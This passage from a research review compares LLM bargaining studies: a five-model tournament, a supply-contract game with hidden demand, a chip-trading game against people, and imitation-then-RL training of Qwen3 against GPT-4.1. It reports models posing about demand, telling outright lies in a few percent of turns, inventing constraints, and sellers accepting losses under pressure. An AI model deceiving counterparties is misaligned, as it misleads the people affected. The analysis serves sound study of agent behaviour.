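o3 had the highest share and the highest deal rate in both roles, even though a model that demands more would normally lose more deals. As a seller, its deal rate was only 0.4 percentage points above GPT-4.1's, a difference of eight negotiations out of 2,000. Flash had the smallest share and the fewest deals as a buyer, but it did about as well as GPT-4.1 as a seller.

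Sellers took more than half of the gains in 20 of the 25 pairings. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the seller's first move, which sets the starting price for the negotiation. To isolate the effect, they use the games in which a model played itself, because both sides are then equally skilled. In those games the seller's share was 51.5% for DeepSeek-V3, 61.1% for GPT-4.1, 63.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 67.7% for o3 and 70.2% for Flash. DeepSeek-V3 split the gains almost equally under the same rules, so posting the first price can't be enough by itself to produce a large advantage. The tournament has no games in which the buyer opens, so it can't separate the effect of the role from the effect of the first move.

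Language models don't always do better as sellers. In an earlier experiment, reported in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), the seller's cost was 40 and the buyer would pay up to 60. Most pairs of models settled below the midpoint of 50, and GPT-4 as a buyer paid only 41 on average. The models, prompts and limits all differed from the tournament's, so the seller's advantage in the tournament may depend on any of them.

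### High openings and fast concessions

The models differed most visibly in their opening prices as sellers. o3's averaged 3.04 times its own limit, while the other four opened at about twice theirs. For the $100 Craigslist item with a seller's limit of $37.50, o3's average ratio would give an opening price of $114, more than the advertised price and more than any buyer in the experiment could pay.

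The *concession rate* is the fraction of the gap between an agent's current price and its limit that the agent gives up in one round. A seller with a limit of $40 who drops from $100 to $70 has conceded $30 of the $60 available, a rate of 0.50. A buyer concedes by raising its offer toward its limit.

| Model | Seller's opening price, as a multiple of its limit | Seller's concession rate | Buyer's first cut from the asking price | Buyer's concession rate |
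|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3.04 | 0.55 | 39% | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.06 | 0.43 | 40% | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.97 | 0.50 | 34% | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.07 | 0.52 | 36% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.14 | 0.54 | 37% | 0.67 |

As a seller, o3 conceded faster than any other model, yet it earned the most. It had room to concede because it opened so high. If it gave up 55% of the distance between 3.04 times its limit and the limit itself, its price would still be 1.92 times the limit, close to where the other sellers opened. It could make a concession that looked generous and still have nearly as much room to bargain as they had at the start.

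Bergemann and colleagues conclude that aggressive openings, measured concessions and patience go together with good results. The table supports this only in part. Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly as successful a seller as o3, although it opened at a lower price than GPT-4.1 and Flash, which earned 15 points less. It stood out by conceding more slowly than any other seller. It also lost the most deals, so it does show the usual tradeoff between share and deal rate.

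"Accommodating" also doesn't fully describe Flash as a buyer. The paper lists low aggressiveness among its traits, yet its first counter-offer cut more from the asking price than those of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. It then conceded much faster than any other model, and its negotiations were the shortest, averaging 5.7 rounds compared with 7.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A merely accommodating buyer would have closed more deals than the others, but Flash failed to close one worthwhile deal in seven, which suggests that it also tended to give up early.

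Among buyers, the more slowly a model concedes, the larger its share, without exception from o3 down to Flash. But there are only five data points, and the models differ in many ways besides their pace. The link is also partly built into the measure, because a buyer that gives up more of its room in each round will usually end at a worse price. A better test would hold the model constant and force it to open higher or concede more slowly.

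The prompt is another reason for caution. It recommended aggressive openings, shrinking concessions, precise numbers and pressure, and o3 may just have followed this advice further than the others. Every model received the same advice, so the prompt doesn't explain the differences between them, but the tournament doesn't show how any of them would bargain without it.

Evidence from outside the tournament makes the conclusion more plausible. Bergemann and colleagues cite a study by Backus, Blake, Larsen and Tadelis (2020) of more than 25 million eBay negotiations, in which more patient buyers obtained lower prices. They also cite Green and Plunkett (2022), who used eBay's records to train neural networks to bargain. The networks did better than human buyers by opening more aggressively and bargaining for longer.

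### Sales that should not have happened

The 200 no-gain listings should have produced no sales, because the prompt forbade loss-making deals and required the model to calculate its profit before every offer or acceptance. Most pairings followed these rules almost perfectly, and nearly all the exceptions involved o3 as the buyer.

| Seller facing o3 | Loss-making sales | Out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
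| GPT-4.1 | 11.5% | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.5% | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 1 |
| o3 | 0.0% | 0 |

In these sales, o3 stayed within its limit as buyer, but the seller accepted less than its minimum. Suppose the seller needs at least $42, the buyer can pay at most $35, and they agree on $30. The buyer gains $5 and the seller loses $12, so they lose $7 between them. The sale would still raise the buyer's average profit, so a buyer judged only by its own earnings would have a reason to seek such sales.

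In no-gain negotiations, the five models made 55 loss-making sales, 50 of them to o3. GPT-4.1 made 23 of these sales, in 2.3% of its 1,000 no-gain negotiations as a seller. GPT-4.1 and both Gemini models sold at a loss only to o3, and never in the 800 no-gain negotiations each had with other buyers. Bergemann and colleagues see a general weakness in the seller's role, because models broke their limits more often when selling than when buying, but the concentration of losses in sales to o3 suggests a narrower cause.

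So a model that respects its limit against four opponents can fail against a fifth. In these cases, GPT-4.1 would have looked completely reliable as a seller if it had been tested only against weak or polite opponents. The authors attribute the failures to o3's pressure wearing weaker sellers down. This fits the pattern, but they don't analyse the messages to find out which arguments or offers led to the sales.

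When gains from trade existed, every model broke its own limit in less than 1% of negotiations. A seller is less likely to make this mistake in those cases because many of the prices under discussion are acceptable to it.

### Does the price follow the buyer's limit?

Bergemann and colleagues interpret the tournament as *price discrimination*, charging different customers different prices for the same thing. In its extreme form, first-degree price discrimination, each customer pays the most they are willing to pay. A shop with a price tag can't do this because it doesn't know who would pay more. A seller who haggles can start very high and come down in steps, and a buyer with a high limit may accept before the price has fallen far. On this reading, o3's high opening leaves room for many different final prices, and its quick concessions keep buyers with low limits from leaving. A buyer that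 concedes quickly, like Flash, reveals how much it can pay without the seller having to probe.

The evidence offered for price discrimination is that o3, as a seller, took 88.4% of the gains when bargaining with Flash but only 67.7% when bargaining with itself. But every pairing used the same listings, so the gap came from how the two buyers bargained rather than from their limits. o3 was exploiting Flash's weaker bargaining, whereas price discrimination in the economists' sense requires the price to rise with the buyer's limit when everything else stays the same.

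The deal rates provide better evidence of that. If a seller fixed one price for each listing and never moved, it could close 95.6% of its worthwhile sales, as o3 did, only by setting prices so close to its own limit that it took about 14% of the gains in those sales. (This is this reference's own calculation, based on how the researchers draw the buyers' limits.) o3 took 77%, which is possible only if buyers with higher limits paid more. But the same is true of DeepSeek-V3, the weakest seller, which took 49.6% when fixed prices with its deal rate of 92.1% would have given it about 22%. All five sellers' prices therefore rose with the buyer's limit, including those of the four that opened at about twice their cost.

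This could happen without the sellers inferring anything. Suppose two buyers both open at $40, one with a limit of $60 and the other with a limit of $100, and each raises its next offer by half the gap between its opening offer and its limit. They now offer $50 and $70. The second buyer pays more because it concedes in proportion to that gap, even if the seller treats both buyers the same way. To test whether the seller is deliberately discovering the limit, a researcher would have to change only the buyer's limit and examine how the seller's offers respond. The tournament's published results don't include this comparison.

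The results by price level are less relevant to the question than they seem. Bergemann and colleagues sort the negotiations into five equal groups by the model's own price limit. Among buyers, o3's share stayed between 44% and 50% in all five groups, while Flash's rose from 17% in the lowest group to 30% in the highest. Flash's deal rate also rose, from 80% in the second group to 90% in the highest. They argue that strong negotiators scale their offers to the value of the item, while weak ones need the wide margins of expensive items to do reasonably well.

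Flash fits this account, and GPT-4.1 mostly does as a buyer, with shares from 26% to 39%. DeepSeek-V3 doesn't fit, because its share as a buyer varied by only 6.4 points between groups, almost the same as o3's 6.1, although it earned 12 points less than o3 on average. Among sellers, GPT-4.1 was the most consistent, at 3.8 points, but came third. A steady share across price levels shows that a model adjusts to the size of the numbers, whether or not it bargains well. And because the groups mix cheap and expensive products, a higher limit mostly means a more valuable item, so the comparison is weak evidence of how two buyers with different limits would fare over the same item.

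### How much careful buyers would have kept

The previous section derived a ceiling of about 37% on the seller's average share when buyers reply optimally, counting failed deals as zero. Multiplying each seller's share by its deal rate makes the tournament results comparable with that ceiling. The products are 45.7% for DeepSeek-V3, 54.7% for Flash, 54.9% for GPT-4.1, 66.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 73.6% for o3. Bergemann and colleagues rank the models by this product, but the comparison with the ceiling is this reference's own.

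An average could hide a few very weak buyers, and Flash is an obvious candidate. The paper's appendix gives shares and deal rates for every pairing, so the same multiplication works for each of them:

| Buyer | o3 sells | Gemini 2.5 Pro sells | GPT-4.1 sells | Flash sells | DeepSeek-V3 sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 67% | 66% | 44% | 46% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 61% | 49% | 47% | 39% |
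| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 71% | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71% | 64% | 59% | 61% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81% | 69% | 62% | 62% | 53% |

The seller's take is above the ceiling in 24 of the 25 pairings. The exception is DeepSeek-V3 selling to o3, where it is 36.7%, just below the ceiling. So the problem isn't confined to Flash. Even o3, as a buyer, gave the two strongest sellers far more than it had to.

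The tournament meets only one of the two conditions for this ceiling. In the listings with gains from trade, the sampling formulas spread the buyers' limits evenly upwards from the seller's limit, because the buyer's range always begins below the seller's. This assumes the researchers chose the 400 listings without further selection. The tournament doesn't meet the other condition, because the buyers didn't know the seller's limit.

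Hiding the seller's limit can raise the ceiling. A buyer could then earn most of its profit in deals with low-cost sellers, where the gains are larger and the same number of dollars is a smaller share of them. To allow for this, one can measure every dollar of buyer's profit against the largest gain it could possibly have come from. If T is the highest possible buyer's limit, s₀ the lowest possible seller's limit and s̄ the average seller's limit, the ceiling becomes at most

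$$\frac{1}{e}\cdot\frac{T-s_0}{T-\bar s}$$

For a Craigslist item posted at $100, T is $105, s₀ is $30 and s̄ is $37.50, which gives a ceiling of 41%. The highest ceiling in the catalogue would be 59%, for an Amazon product whose price had never changed. These ceilings are generous because they are calculated as if every seller had the lowest possible cost whenever the buyer makes a profit.

With the higher ceiling, the results for DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1 and Flash as sellers are hard to judge, because the right figure depends on the mix of products. But all ten pairings in which o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro sold are above 59%, so their buyers still can't have been replying optimally to how they sold. Small errors in the inputs don't change this. Deals outside a player's limit slightly distort the deal rates, but they make up less than 1% of these negotiations.

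In the imitation argument behind the ceiling, a buyer with a limit of $100 can bargain exactly as it would with a limit of $70 and quit at the same point. If the buyers had done this whenever it was profitable, the sellers' take would have fallen below the ceiling. They evidently let their real limits influence what they offered and accepted, like the two buyers in the example who each concede half of their remaining room.

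This is a demanding standard, because an optimal reply depends on the seller's actual strategy, and a buyer that negotiates only once with an unknown model has little chance to work out that strategy. The buyer's choices may have been sensible given what it knew. But in that case o3's 74% depends on facing buyers that haven't learned how it sells, and a buyer with enough practice against o3 should be able to lower that figure considerably.

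## Models compared with a computed equilibrium and with people

The tournament compares the five models only with one another, so even the best of them could bargain poorly. Finding out requires an outside standard, such as what rational players would do in the same game or what people do.

*LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to compare a model with rational players. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra bargained with itself, and each side's limit was one of ten values from $1,000 to $1,900. When neither side knew the other's limit, the agents closed 91.8% of the worthwhile deals and realised 92.7% of the possible gains. The average price differed from the midpoint by about 8.7% of the gains.

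The paper compares this result with a theoretical maximum of about 74% but cautions that the two aren't directly comparable. That maximum is for an especially unfavourable distribution of limits. The paper doesn't calculate a maximum for its own grid, but the method behind the 84% ceiling in the uniform example gives about 92% here. (In steps of $100, the average gap in completed trades must be at least 4.5, and making every worthwhile trade would give an average of only 3.7.) So Gemini did about as well as equilibrium players could have, rather than far better, as a comparison with 74% would suggest.

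Deng and colleagues also ran games in which both sides knew both limits, and compared the prices with Rubinstein's formula. Their prompts didn't state a cost of delay, so they inferred it from the prices. When the prompt described both agents as busy, sellers took about 78% of the gains, as the formula predicts for players who value a dollar one round later at 28 cents. When it described them as patient, sellers took about 63%, which implies a value of 59 cents. But almost any steady seller's share above half corresponds to some discount, so the fit is weak evidence that the model weighed the cost of delay. A stricter test would state the cost in advance and check whether the price follows from it.

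### A supply contract with hidden demand

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran a test of this kind in a game with private information. A manufacturer and a shop negotiate a quantity and a total payment. Each unit costs $30 to make and retails at $60. A high-demand shop sells 80 units on average and a low-demand shop sells 40, each with a standard deviation of 10. Both sides know all of this, but only the shop knows which kind it is. The manufacturer knows only that the two kinds are equally likely.

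Because a unit costs half its retail price, the two sides create the most value together when the shop orders a quantity equal to its average demand. After allowing for unsold stock, the gains from trade are about $2,161 when demand is high and $961 when it is low. Trade can produce a gain in every scenario, so every failed negotiation wastes money.

The sides take turns making offers for up to ten rounds. Delay reduces profits as in Rubinstein's model, and each side has its own patience factor. With a factor of 0.9, a profit of $1,000 agreed in round three counts as $810, and with a factor of 0.4 it counts as $160. The agents only read about this discount in their prompts and don't wait between rounds, so Liang and Xu describe the discounted results as a stress test.

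Their benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each reply must be the best one given what earlier offers have revealed. It comes from a 2015 paper by Feng, Lai and Lu, *Dynamic Bargaining in a Supply Chain with Asymmetric Demand Information*.

A high-demand shop may want to pose as a low-demand one. Suppose both kinds of shop get a fraction s of the gains. A low-demand shop then pays 2,161 − 961s dollars for its 40 units. A high-demand shop that orders the same 40 units will sell practically all of them for $2,400, so it earns 239 + 961s. If it orders 80 units openly, it earns 2,161s. Posing therefore earns it more only if s is below about 20%, which happens when the shop is much less patient than the manufacturer. In those cases, the low-demand shop has to order slightly fewer than 40 units, few enough that a high-demand shop wouldn't want to copy it.

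In this equilibrium, a shop that makes the first offer reveals its type through the quantity it asks for, and the manufacturer accepts at once. If the manufacturer makes the first offer, a high-demand shop accepts, while a low-demand shop refuses and makes a counter-offer that the manufacturer accepts in round two. Bargaining lasts 1.25 rounds on average across the whole design. Feng and colleagues solved only the games in which the manufacturer makes the first offer, so Liang and Xu derived the solution for the others.

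### Good contracts, reached late

Liang and Xu tested nine models, one from each of three companies in each of three tiers. The flagships were GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max; the mid-tier models were GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3-32B; and the baselines were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen2.5-14B. Newer models have since replaced the flagships. In the main experiment, each model bargained with itself under 16 conditions: two levels of demand, two choices of who opens, and four pairs of patience factors. Each model repeated each condition 15 times, for a total of 2,160 negotiations. The prompts gave the agents all the formulas but no advice on which contract to offer.

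| | Deal rate | Rounds | Possible gains realised, ignoring delay | Possible gains realised, counting delay | Loss-making contracts, out of all deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 100.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| All models | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% | 6.5% |
| Equilibrium | 100.0% | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% | none |

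Liang and Xu conclude that a model's capability determines how much value it creates, but this holds only when delay isn't penalised. When it is, every tier realises about two thirds of the possible gains, because the flagships reach better contracts but take longer. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a baseline model, then scores highest at 79%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 77%, while the flagship Qwen3-Max scores lowest at 51%. Liang and Xu also attribute 66% of the explained variation in undiscounted efficiency to capability, but the factors in the design explain only 7% of the total variation, so capability accounts for about 5% of the total.

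The difference in loss-making contracts is much larger, but it comes mainly from two of the three baseline models. GPT-4o-mini made such contracts in 36.2% of its deals and Qwen2.5-14B in 20.0%, compared with 2.9% for the third baseline, Gemini-2.5-Flash. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B are the only two of the nine models that don't work through a problem at length before answering. They are also the oldest, so the study can't show which of these differences matters.

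In the tournament, sellers accepted losses mostly when they faced o3, but in Liang and Xu's game, weak models lost money against copies of themselves, often through bad arithmetic. One low-demand shop offered $2,400 for 40 units and noted privately that this left "a small profit margin". The shop was offering the full retail price of $60 a unit, so it couldn't have made a profit even by selling everything, and its expected loss was $239. Shops overpaid in 109 of the 138 loss-making contracts, probably because a shop has to estimate its sales, while a manufacturer only has to multiply its cost by the quantity.

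### Why the models took longer

Liang and Xu explain the delay by saying that the models understand the structure of the game but use rules of thumb instead of the equilibrium strategy. The clearest example is a manufacturer's opening offer, which in equilibrium only a high-demand shop would accept. The models instead opened at 60.5 units on average, roughly halfway between the two levels of demand, which suits neither kind of shop.

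But this can't be the main cause of the delay, because negotiations took about as long when the shop opened (2.97 rounds, compared with 2.99). Shops that opened revealed their type, asking for 77.8 units on average with high demand and 41.6 with low demand. The two sides then kept haggling over the price, although they had nearly settled the quantity.

The prompt may have encouraged this, because both sides were told that the proposer gets a larger share than the responder. A model that takes this literally has a reason to reject a good offer so that it can make the next one. Liang and Xu don't test this, but when they removed the cost of delay from the prompt, negotiations between equally patient agents lengthened from 3.39 rounds to 4.02, so the models had given that cost some weight.

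The models also departed from equilibrium in how often high-demand shops posed as low-demand ones. A separate model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read the shops' messages and private reasoning and labelled each turn. It found high-demand shops posing in 13.8% of turns and low-demand shops in 1.3%, a difference in the direction the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that high-demand shops pose most often when they are impatient, but they did so least often then, in 9.2% of turns, compared with 17.8% when both sides were patient.

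This may not have reduced the shops' profits, although Liang and Xu treat it as a gap between behaviour and theory. In the setting with the least patient shops, high-demand shops paid an average of $46.07 a unit and low-demand shops $44.29. At those prices, a high-demand shop earned about $930 by ordering its usual quantity and would have earned about $650 by ordering like a low-demand shop. The manufacturers bargained so much less hard than equilibrium players that high-demand shops had no reason to pose as low-demand ones.

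In equilibrium, a player benefits if the other side knows it is patient. But when Liang and Xu fixed the true discount factor at 0.9 and varied the one in the prompt, five of the nine models earned more as buyers when the prompt gave a lower factor, which means less patience. GPT-4o-mini gained the most, about $278 per negotiation. Liang and Xu picked the best of three settings after seeing the results, so the size of these gains is partly luck. As sellers, all nine models did best on average with the true factor.

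Messages helped only a little. When the agents could exchange only numerical offers, the deal rate fell from 98.9% to 96.4% and the gains realised, ignoring delay, fell from 95.4% to 92.8%. These untrained models rarely lied outright about demand. The classifier found such lies in 4.0% of high-demand shops' turns and 1.4% of low-demand shops' turns. It found invented constraints in 9.4% of turns across both sides. Nobody checked the classifier's labels against human judgments, so these rates are rough.

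### People, models and a trading program

Liang and Xu had no human players, though they cite a 2021 experiment by Davis and Hyndman in which people with private information usually reached supply agreements with little delay. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared people and models directly in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, but with three players instead of two.

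Each player starts with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. For every other colour, each player has a private value between 10 cents and $1.00, with all values equally likely. Players take turns proposing a swap, such as four red chips for three green ones, and each makes three proposals. If both other players accept, the software picks one of them at random. The players can't send messages.

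The researchers recruited 216 people in the United States and paid them their gains from one of two games. They then gave the same starting positions to groups of GPT-4o agents, Gemini 1.5 Pro agents and Bayesian agents. Each group contained only one kind of player. A Bayesian agent is a program written for this game. It assigns a probability to every set of values the others might have, proposes the swap with the highest expected gain for itself, and rules out values that don't fit the replies.

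The score is the group's total gain divided by the largest total gain possible without making anyone worse off. This maximum assumes a planner knows everyone's values, so it isn't an equilibrium.

| | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours | Proposer's average gain per accepted swap (three colours) | Chips given per chip received (three colours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
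| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% | $0.33 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% | $3.17 | 0.94 |

With three colours, GPT-4o achieved 62% of the maximum and people achieved 59%. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the standard errors are three and four points, so the true gap could be several points in either direction. Only GPT-4o matched people, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did much worse. Both models date from May 2024.

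People and GPT-4o reached these similar totals in different ways. People mostly offered about as many chips as they asked for, and other players often refused. GPT-4o gave away far more chips than it received, and the other copies usually accepted. This generosity barely affects the score within a group of copies, because one player's loss is another's gain. Against a tougher opponent, it could lower GPT-4o's score substantially, but the experiment has no games that would show by how much.

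Qian and colleagues interpret the people's even swaps as a sign of fairness. But trading chips one for one can divide the gains unequally, because a player can swap a chip worth 10 cents to them for one worth 90. In the survey after the games, 112 responses described maximising profit as a strategy and 56 described collaboration. People may have proposed equal numbers of chips simply because it was easy to do when nobody could see anyone else's values.

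The Bayesian agents' high score has a similar limitation. These agents assume that the others will accept any profitable swap, which is always true in a group of Bayesian agents. People sometimes turn down a small profit, so the agents might do worse with people.

### What an equal split would miss

In the chip game, different behaviour produced similar totals, so the totals were misleading. An equal split can be just as misleading in the supply game, for which Liang and Xu computed the share each side should get under every pair of patience factors.

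| Shop's patience | Manufacturer's patience | Shop's share in equilibrium | Shop's actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 51% | 51.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 25% | 51.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 13% | 40.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 91% | 70.9% |

In the second row, the manufacturer is more patient than the shop and would take three quarters of the gains in equilibrium, but it took less than half. Comparing the results with an equal split would hide this shortfall, because the first two rows look equally good by that measure. In the last row, the shop took much less than its equilibrium share, though the same comparison would make it look greedy and the manufacturer weak. The models responded to large differences in patience, but not nearly enough.

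Comparing results with an equal split also doesn't detect late agreements, because an even division gets the same score in round one as in round five. Miceli-Barone and colleagues train both sides together and use a cooperative midpoint as a reference. Comparing results with that midpoint shows who gained from training, but not whether either side could have done better.

Results varied widely around the averages in the table. Even among the flagships, the shop's share had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. When models bargained with themselves, shops averaged 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Liang and Xu also varied who opened, which Bergemann and colleagues didn't do in their tournament. Shops got 54.1% when they opened and 52.8% when they didn't, so the first move gave little advantage in this game.

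A model can also profit by departing from the equilibrium. When the three flagship models bargained with one another, Gemini-3-Pro took the largest share in both roles, 67% as the shop and 48% as the manufacturer. Its results as the shop were the furthest from equilibrium, because the other two models let it take more than rational opponents would have.

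## Imitation followed by reinforcement learning: Qwen3 against GPT-4.1

After the tournament, Bergemann and colleagues trained two much smaller models to bargain, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, have roughly 8 and 14 billion weights. Imitation made both much tougher bargainers, but reinforcement learning returned them almost exactly to where they had started. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this reversal to the reward, but their results fully support that explanation for only one of the four combinations of model and role.

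### Copying DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 produced the transcripts under the tournament's rules, with the same strategic advice in its prompt. Splitting the transcripts into single turns lets the model train on openings, counter-offers and exits separately.

The researchers removed DeepSeek-R1's private reasoning from the earlier turns in each single-turn exercise but kept it in the turn to be copied. For the fifth turn of a negotiation, for example, Qwen3 receives the offers and messages from the first four turns and must produce both the reasoning and the move for the fifth. DeepSeek-R1's earlier reasoning won't be available in a live negotiation, so a model that had learned to rely on it would do worse.

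### Scoring live negotiations

In the second stage, Qwen3 negotiated with GPT-4.1, which stayed the same throughout. The software randomly assigned Qwen3 the role of buyer or seller and had it play each case eight times. A fixed opponent makes the scores easier to compare over time and avoids the risk that two models training together drift into an odd pattern that works only between them.

The reward for each negotiation has four parts:

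$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{parsing}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{execution}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{constraints}} + R_{\text{utility}}$$

| Part | What it measures | Range | Most it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Fraction of the agent's messages that contain a valid block of commands | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Execution | Fraction of those blocks that run successfully | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Constraints | Half a point for not accepting a deal worse than one the agent had refused, and half for not proposing terms worse than ones the opponent had refused | 0, 0.5 or 1 | 0.5 |
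| Utility | The agent's surplus share if there is a deal, otherwise zero | 0 to 1 | 1.0 |

The total therefore runs from 0 to 2.5. An agent that makes no mistakes with its commands or the order of its offers scores 1.5 if it walks away and 2.0 if it closes a deal at an even split. The first two parts are meant to give the model something to learn from while successful deals are still rare.

Despite its name, the constraints part doesn't check whether the agent respects its own limit. Selling below that limit gives a utility score of zero, the same as walking away.

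The instructions take about 2,500 tokens and each round adds about 1,100 to the text the model has to read, so a long negotiation could exceed the training limit of 13,312. When one did, the software inserted a command to quit and gave the whole negotiation a score of zero. It recorded the inserted turn as a padding token, which the model never writes in normal use, so that training wouldn't change the probability of any real word. An earlier version recorded it as a double quotation mark, which pushed the model to avoid quotation marks late in long negotiations.

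### What each stage changed

The researchers tested each model untrained, after imitation, and after both stages. Each version played both roles against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that took no part in the training. Each of these 24 combinations bargained over 400 cases with gains from trade and 400 without, for 19,200 negotiations in total. The results for the cases with gains were as follows, with surplus shares counting only completed deals:

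| Qwen3 model and role | Opponent | Share, untrained | Share, after imitation | Share, after both | Deal rate, untrained | Deal rate, after imitation | Deal rate, after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | GPT-4.1 | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% | 70.0% | 86.3% | 69.8% |
| 8B buyer | o3-mini | 11.2% | 36.1% | 11.6% | 66.8% | 79.3% | 69.5% |
| 8B seller | GPT-4.1 | 32.5% | 60.6% | 31.7% | 80.0% | 70.3% | 78.3% |
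| 8B seller | o3-mini | 24.8% | 64.8% | 26.1% | 70.3% | 56.5% | 68.5% |
| 14B buyer | GPT-4.1 | 23.3% | 44.8% | 22.0% | 97.3% | 71.8% | 95.5% |
| 14B buyer | o3-mini | 13.0% | 36.8% | 13.0% | 95.3% | 64.3% | 93.5% |
| 14B seller | GPT-4.1 | 39.4% | 58.0% | 40.2% | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| 14B seller | o3-mini | 33.2% | 61.0% | 37.8% | 94.5% | 41.0% | 95.5% |

Imitation raised the share by 18 to 40 percentage points in every row. It lowered the deal rate in six of the eight rows, and the 14B seller went from closing nearly every worthwhile sale to losing more than half of them. The 8B buyer was the exception, closing more deals on better terms. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that this model was so weak at first that imitation mainly taught it to negotiate coherently.

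Reinforcement learning then undid nearly all of this. Fifteen of the sixteen final figures in the table are within three points of the untrained model's.

The imitation results are better than this ending suggests. The 400 cases with gains from trade are the same ones used in the tournament, so the 8B buyer can be compared with the buyers that faced GPT-4.1 there. With failed deals counted as zero, the 8B buyer kept about 35% of the gains after imitation, up from 16%. GPT-4.1 kept 37% when it bought from a copy of itself, and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 23%. (These percentages are this reference's own calculations.) Copying transcripts therefore brought a small model close to GPT-4.1's level as a buyer, though it may have seen some of the test products in training. The researchers set aside only about 268 products for testing, so the test cases must either repeat products with new limits or include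 products from the training set.

Imitation also made the 8B model much better at refusing bad sales. These are the fractions of no-gain cases in which it sold below its own limit:

| 8B seller facing | Untrained | After imitation | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.00% | 0.50% | 4.00% |
| o3-mini | 4.00% | 0.25% | 6.50% |

Against o3-mini, the number of such sales out of 400 fell from 16 before training to 1 after imitation, then rose to 26 after reinforcement learning. The drop after imitation is much larger than the drop in the model's deal rate on worthwhile cases, so it didn't come only from closing fewer deals. The difference between 16 and 26 could be chance, so it is less clear that the final model is worse than the untrained one. The 14B seller sold at a loss in at most one case in 400 at every stage, and neither size of buyer made more than two loss-making deals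 in any reported test.

### Cheap items and an unfamiliar opponent

As in the tournament, the researchers also sorted the cases into five equal groups by the model's own price limit. For buyers, the lowest and highest groups show the effect of each stage most clearly:

| Buyer and opponent | Untrained: lowest, highest | After imitation: lowest, highest | After both: lowest, highest |
|---|---|---|---|
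| 8B, GPT-4.1 | 12.0%, 36.6% | 37.9%, 41.0% | 11.8%, 28.9% |
| 8B, o3-mini | 1.8%, 26.3% | 31.5%, 40.3% | 6.9%, 28.3% |
| 14B, GPT-4.1 | 18.9%, 34.1% | 49.3%, 42.5% | 14.0%, 34.7% |
| 14B, o3-mini | 4.7%, 26.5% | 30.7%, 39.3% | 2.9%, 25.3% |

Untrained buyers with low limits gave away nearly all the gains, especially to o3-mini. Imitation reduced the gap between the best and worst of the five groups from 15–25 points to 7–9, and reinforcement learning widened it again. Bergemann and colleagues conclude that imitation taught the models to scale their offers to the item's value instead of memorising prices.

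For the 14B buyer, part of the improvement could be a side effect of closing fewer deals. A buyer that walks away from its worst deals raises its average share without bargaining any better in the rest. But this can't explain the 8B buyer's results against o3-mini. In the lowest group, its deal rate rose from 66.3% to 73.8% while its share rose from 1.8% to 31.5%. Each group contains only 80 negotiations, but a change this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

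The test against o3-mini also shows that the gains from imitation weren't specific to one opponent. The transcripts contained only DeepSeek-R1, so GPT-4.1 was just as unfamiliar at that stage, which makes this result less surprising than it might seem. The paper reports that every version earned a smaller share against o3-mini than against GPT-4.1, but after imitation both sellers earned a larger share against o3-mini than they had before, while closing fewer sales. For reinforcement learning, o3-mini does test whether gains carry over to a new opponent, but there was little improvement to carry over. The only visible gain is the 14B seller's, whose share against o3-mini ended 4.6 points above the untrained model's.

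### The case against the reward

Bergemann and colleagues describe the two stages as having opposite effects. Imitation makes the model hold out for good terms and leave if it doesn't get them. Reinforcement learning then favours closing a deal, because only a deal can earn a positive utility score.

Suppose the 14B seller, after imitation training, plays one worthwhile case eight times. It closes four sales at a share of 58% and ends the other four without a deal. If every rollout gets full marks on the other parts of the reward, each sale scores 2.08 and each exit scores 1.50. GRPO gives each sale an advantage of +1 and each exit an advantage of −1, so training makes exits less likely. Training would also favor a sale on poor terms over an exit. If seven rollouts ended in exits and one in a sale at a 10% share, that sale would get an advantage of +2.65.

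In a no-gain scenario the agent should always walk away, but the reward doesn't favour doing so. Suppose five rollouts in a group of eight walk away, three accept a loss, and all eight get full marks for their commands and the order of their offers. The table shows their scores under the actual reward and under a version that subtracts 0.5 for a loss.

| Outcome | Rollouts | Actual score | Advantage | Score with penalty | Advantage |
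|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks away | 5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | +0.77 |
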